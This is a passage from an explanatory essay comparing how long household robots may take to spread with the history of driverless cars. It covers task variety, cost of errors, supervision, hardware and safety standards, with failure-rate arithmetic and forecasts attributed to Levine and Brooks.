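| Feature | Driverless cars | Household robots | Effect on the delay, compared with driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of tasks | One task in very many situations | Hundreds of tasks, each in many situations | Longer |
| Cost of an error | Often injury or death | Usually a mess or a breakage, occasionally a fire or an injury | Shorter for most chores |
| Supervision | A driver must watch constantly | A person can guide the robot or check its work afterwards | Shorter |
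| Data from an existing fleet | Owners buy cars anyway, and the cars can record their driving | Few people will buy a robot that can't yet do chores | Longer |
| The machine itself | A mature product before the software existed | Legs that can fall, and hands that wear out | Longer |
| Safety standards | States issue permits for public roads | Separation from people is the accepted method in industry, but is impractical in a home | Shorter in warehouses, longer for humanoids in homes |
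| Common sense at the start | Almost none in 2009 | Supplied in part by vision-language models | Shorter |

The favourable features matter most for robots with a narrow job. A wheeled machine that folds towels or loads a dishwasher can fail one time in ten and still be useful, as long as it fails safely and somebody tidies up. Such robots could therefore spread sooner after their first good demonstrations than driverless taxis did, and Levine's hope that robots will do one useful job by 2027 doesn't require unusual progress.

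The unfavourable features matter most for a robot that runs a household by itself. If it does 50 small tasks a day, a 90% success rate means five failures a day. Over the six months Levine described, it would do about 9,000 tasks, and even at 99.9% it would fail about nine times. Whether that is acceptable depends on which tasks fail, since a badly folded shirt is a minor annoyance and a flood is not.

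Chores interact, which makes their variety a bigger obstacle than it would be if robots could learn each one separately. At the pace of the 2024 study, a team of four could collect basic data for 200 chores in 100 afternoons, but no set of single-task demonstrations covers the combinations of circumstances a robot will meet. A robot clearing a table, for example, has to recognise that one glass is still in use, that another is cracked and that a toddler is reaching for the knife. The same long tail of rare situations held back self-driving cars, but for chores it is spread over many more kinds of activity.

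Google's self-driving project began in 2009 and took about 11 years to reach a public driverless service, in one suburban area. It started with a finished vehicle, which had a single skill to learn. Physical Intelligence was about a year old when Levine gave his median of five years for a robot that can run a house. For his estimate to be right, better perception and common sense would have to cut the time roughly in half while the number of skills rose from one to hundreds. In November 2026, the robot in Ma and colleagues' tests still failed more than two-thirds of the time at tasks it hadn't practised. By 2030, a household robot that works while people are home to correct it is plausible, but one that they can leave alone for months probably isn't.

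Walking humanoids will probably take even longer, because they need better hands and safer legs as well as better software. Brooks expects the meaning of "humanoid" to change before they arrive, as the meaning of "self-driving car" did. He writes that in 15 years there will be plenty of "humanoid robots", but many will have wheels instead of feet and simple grippers instead of fingers. Anyone who forecasts when humanoid robots will arrive should specify whether those would count.
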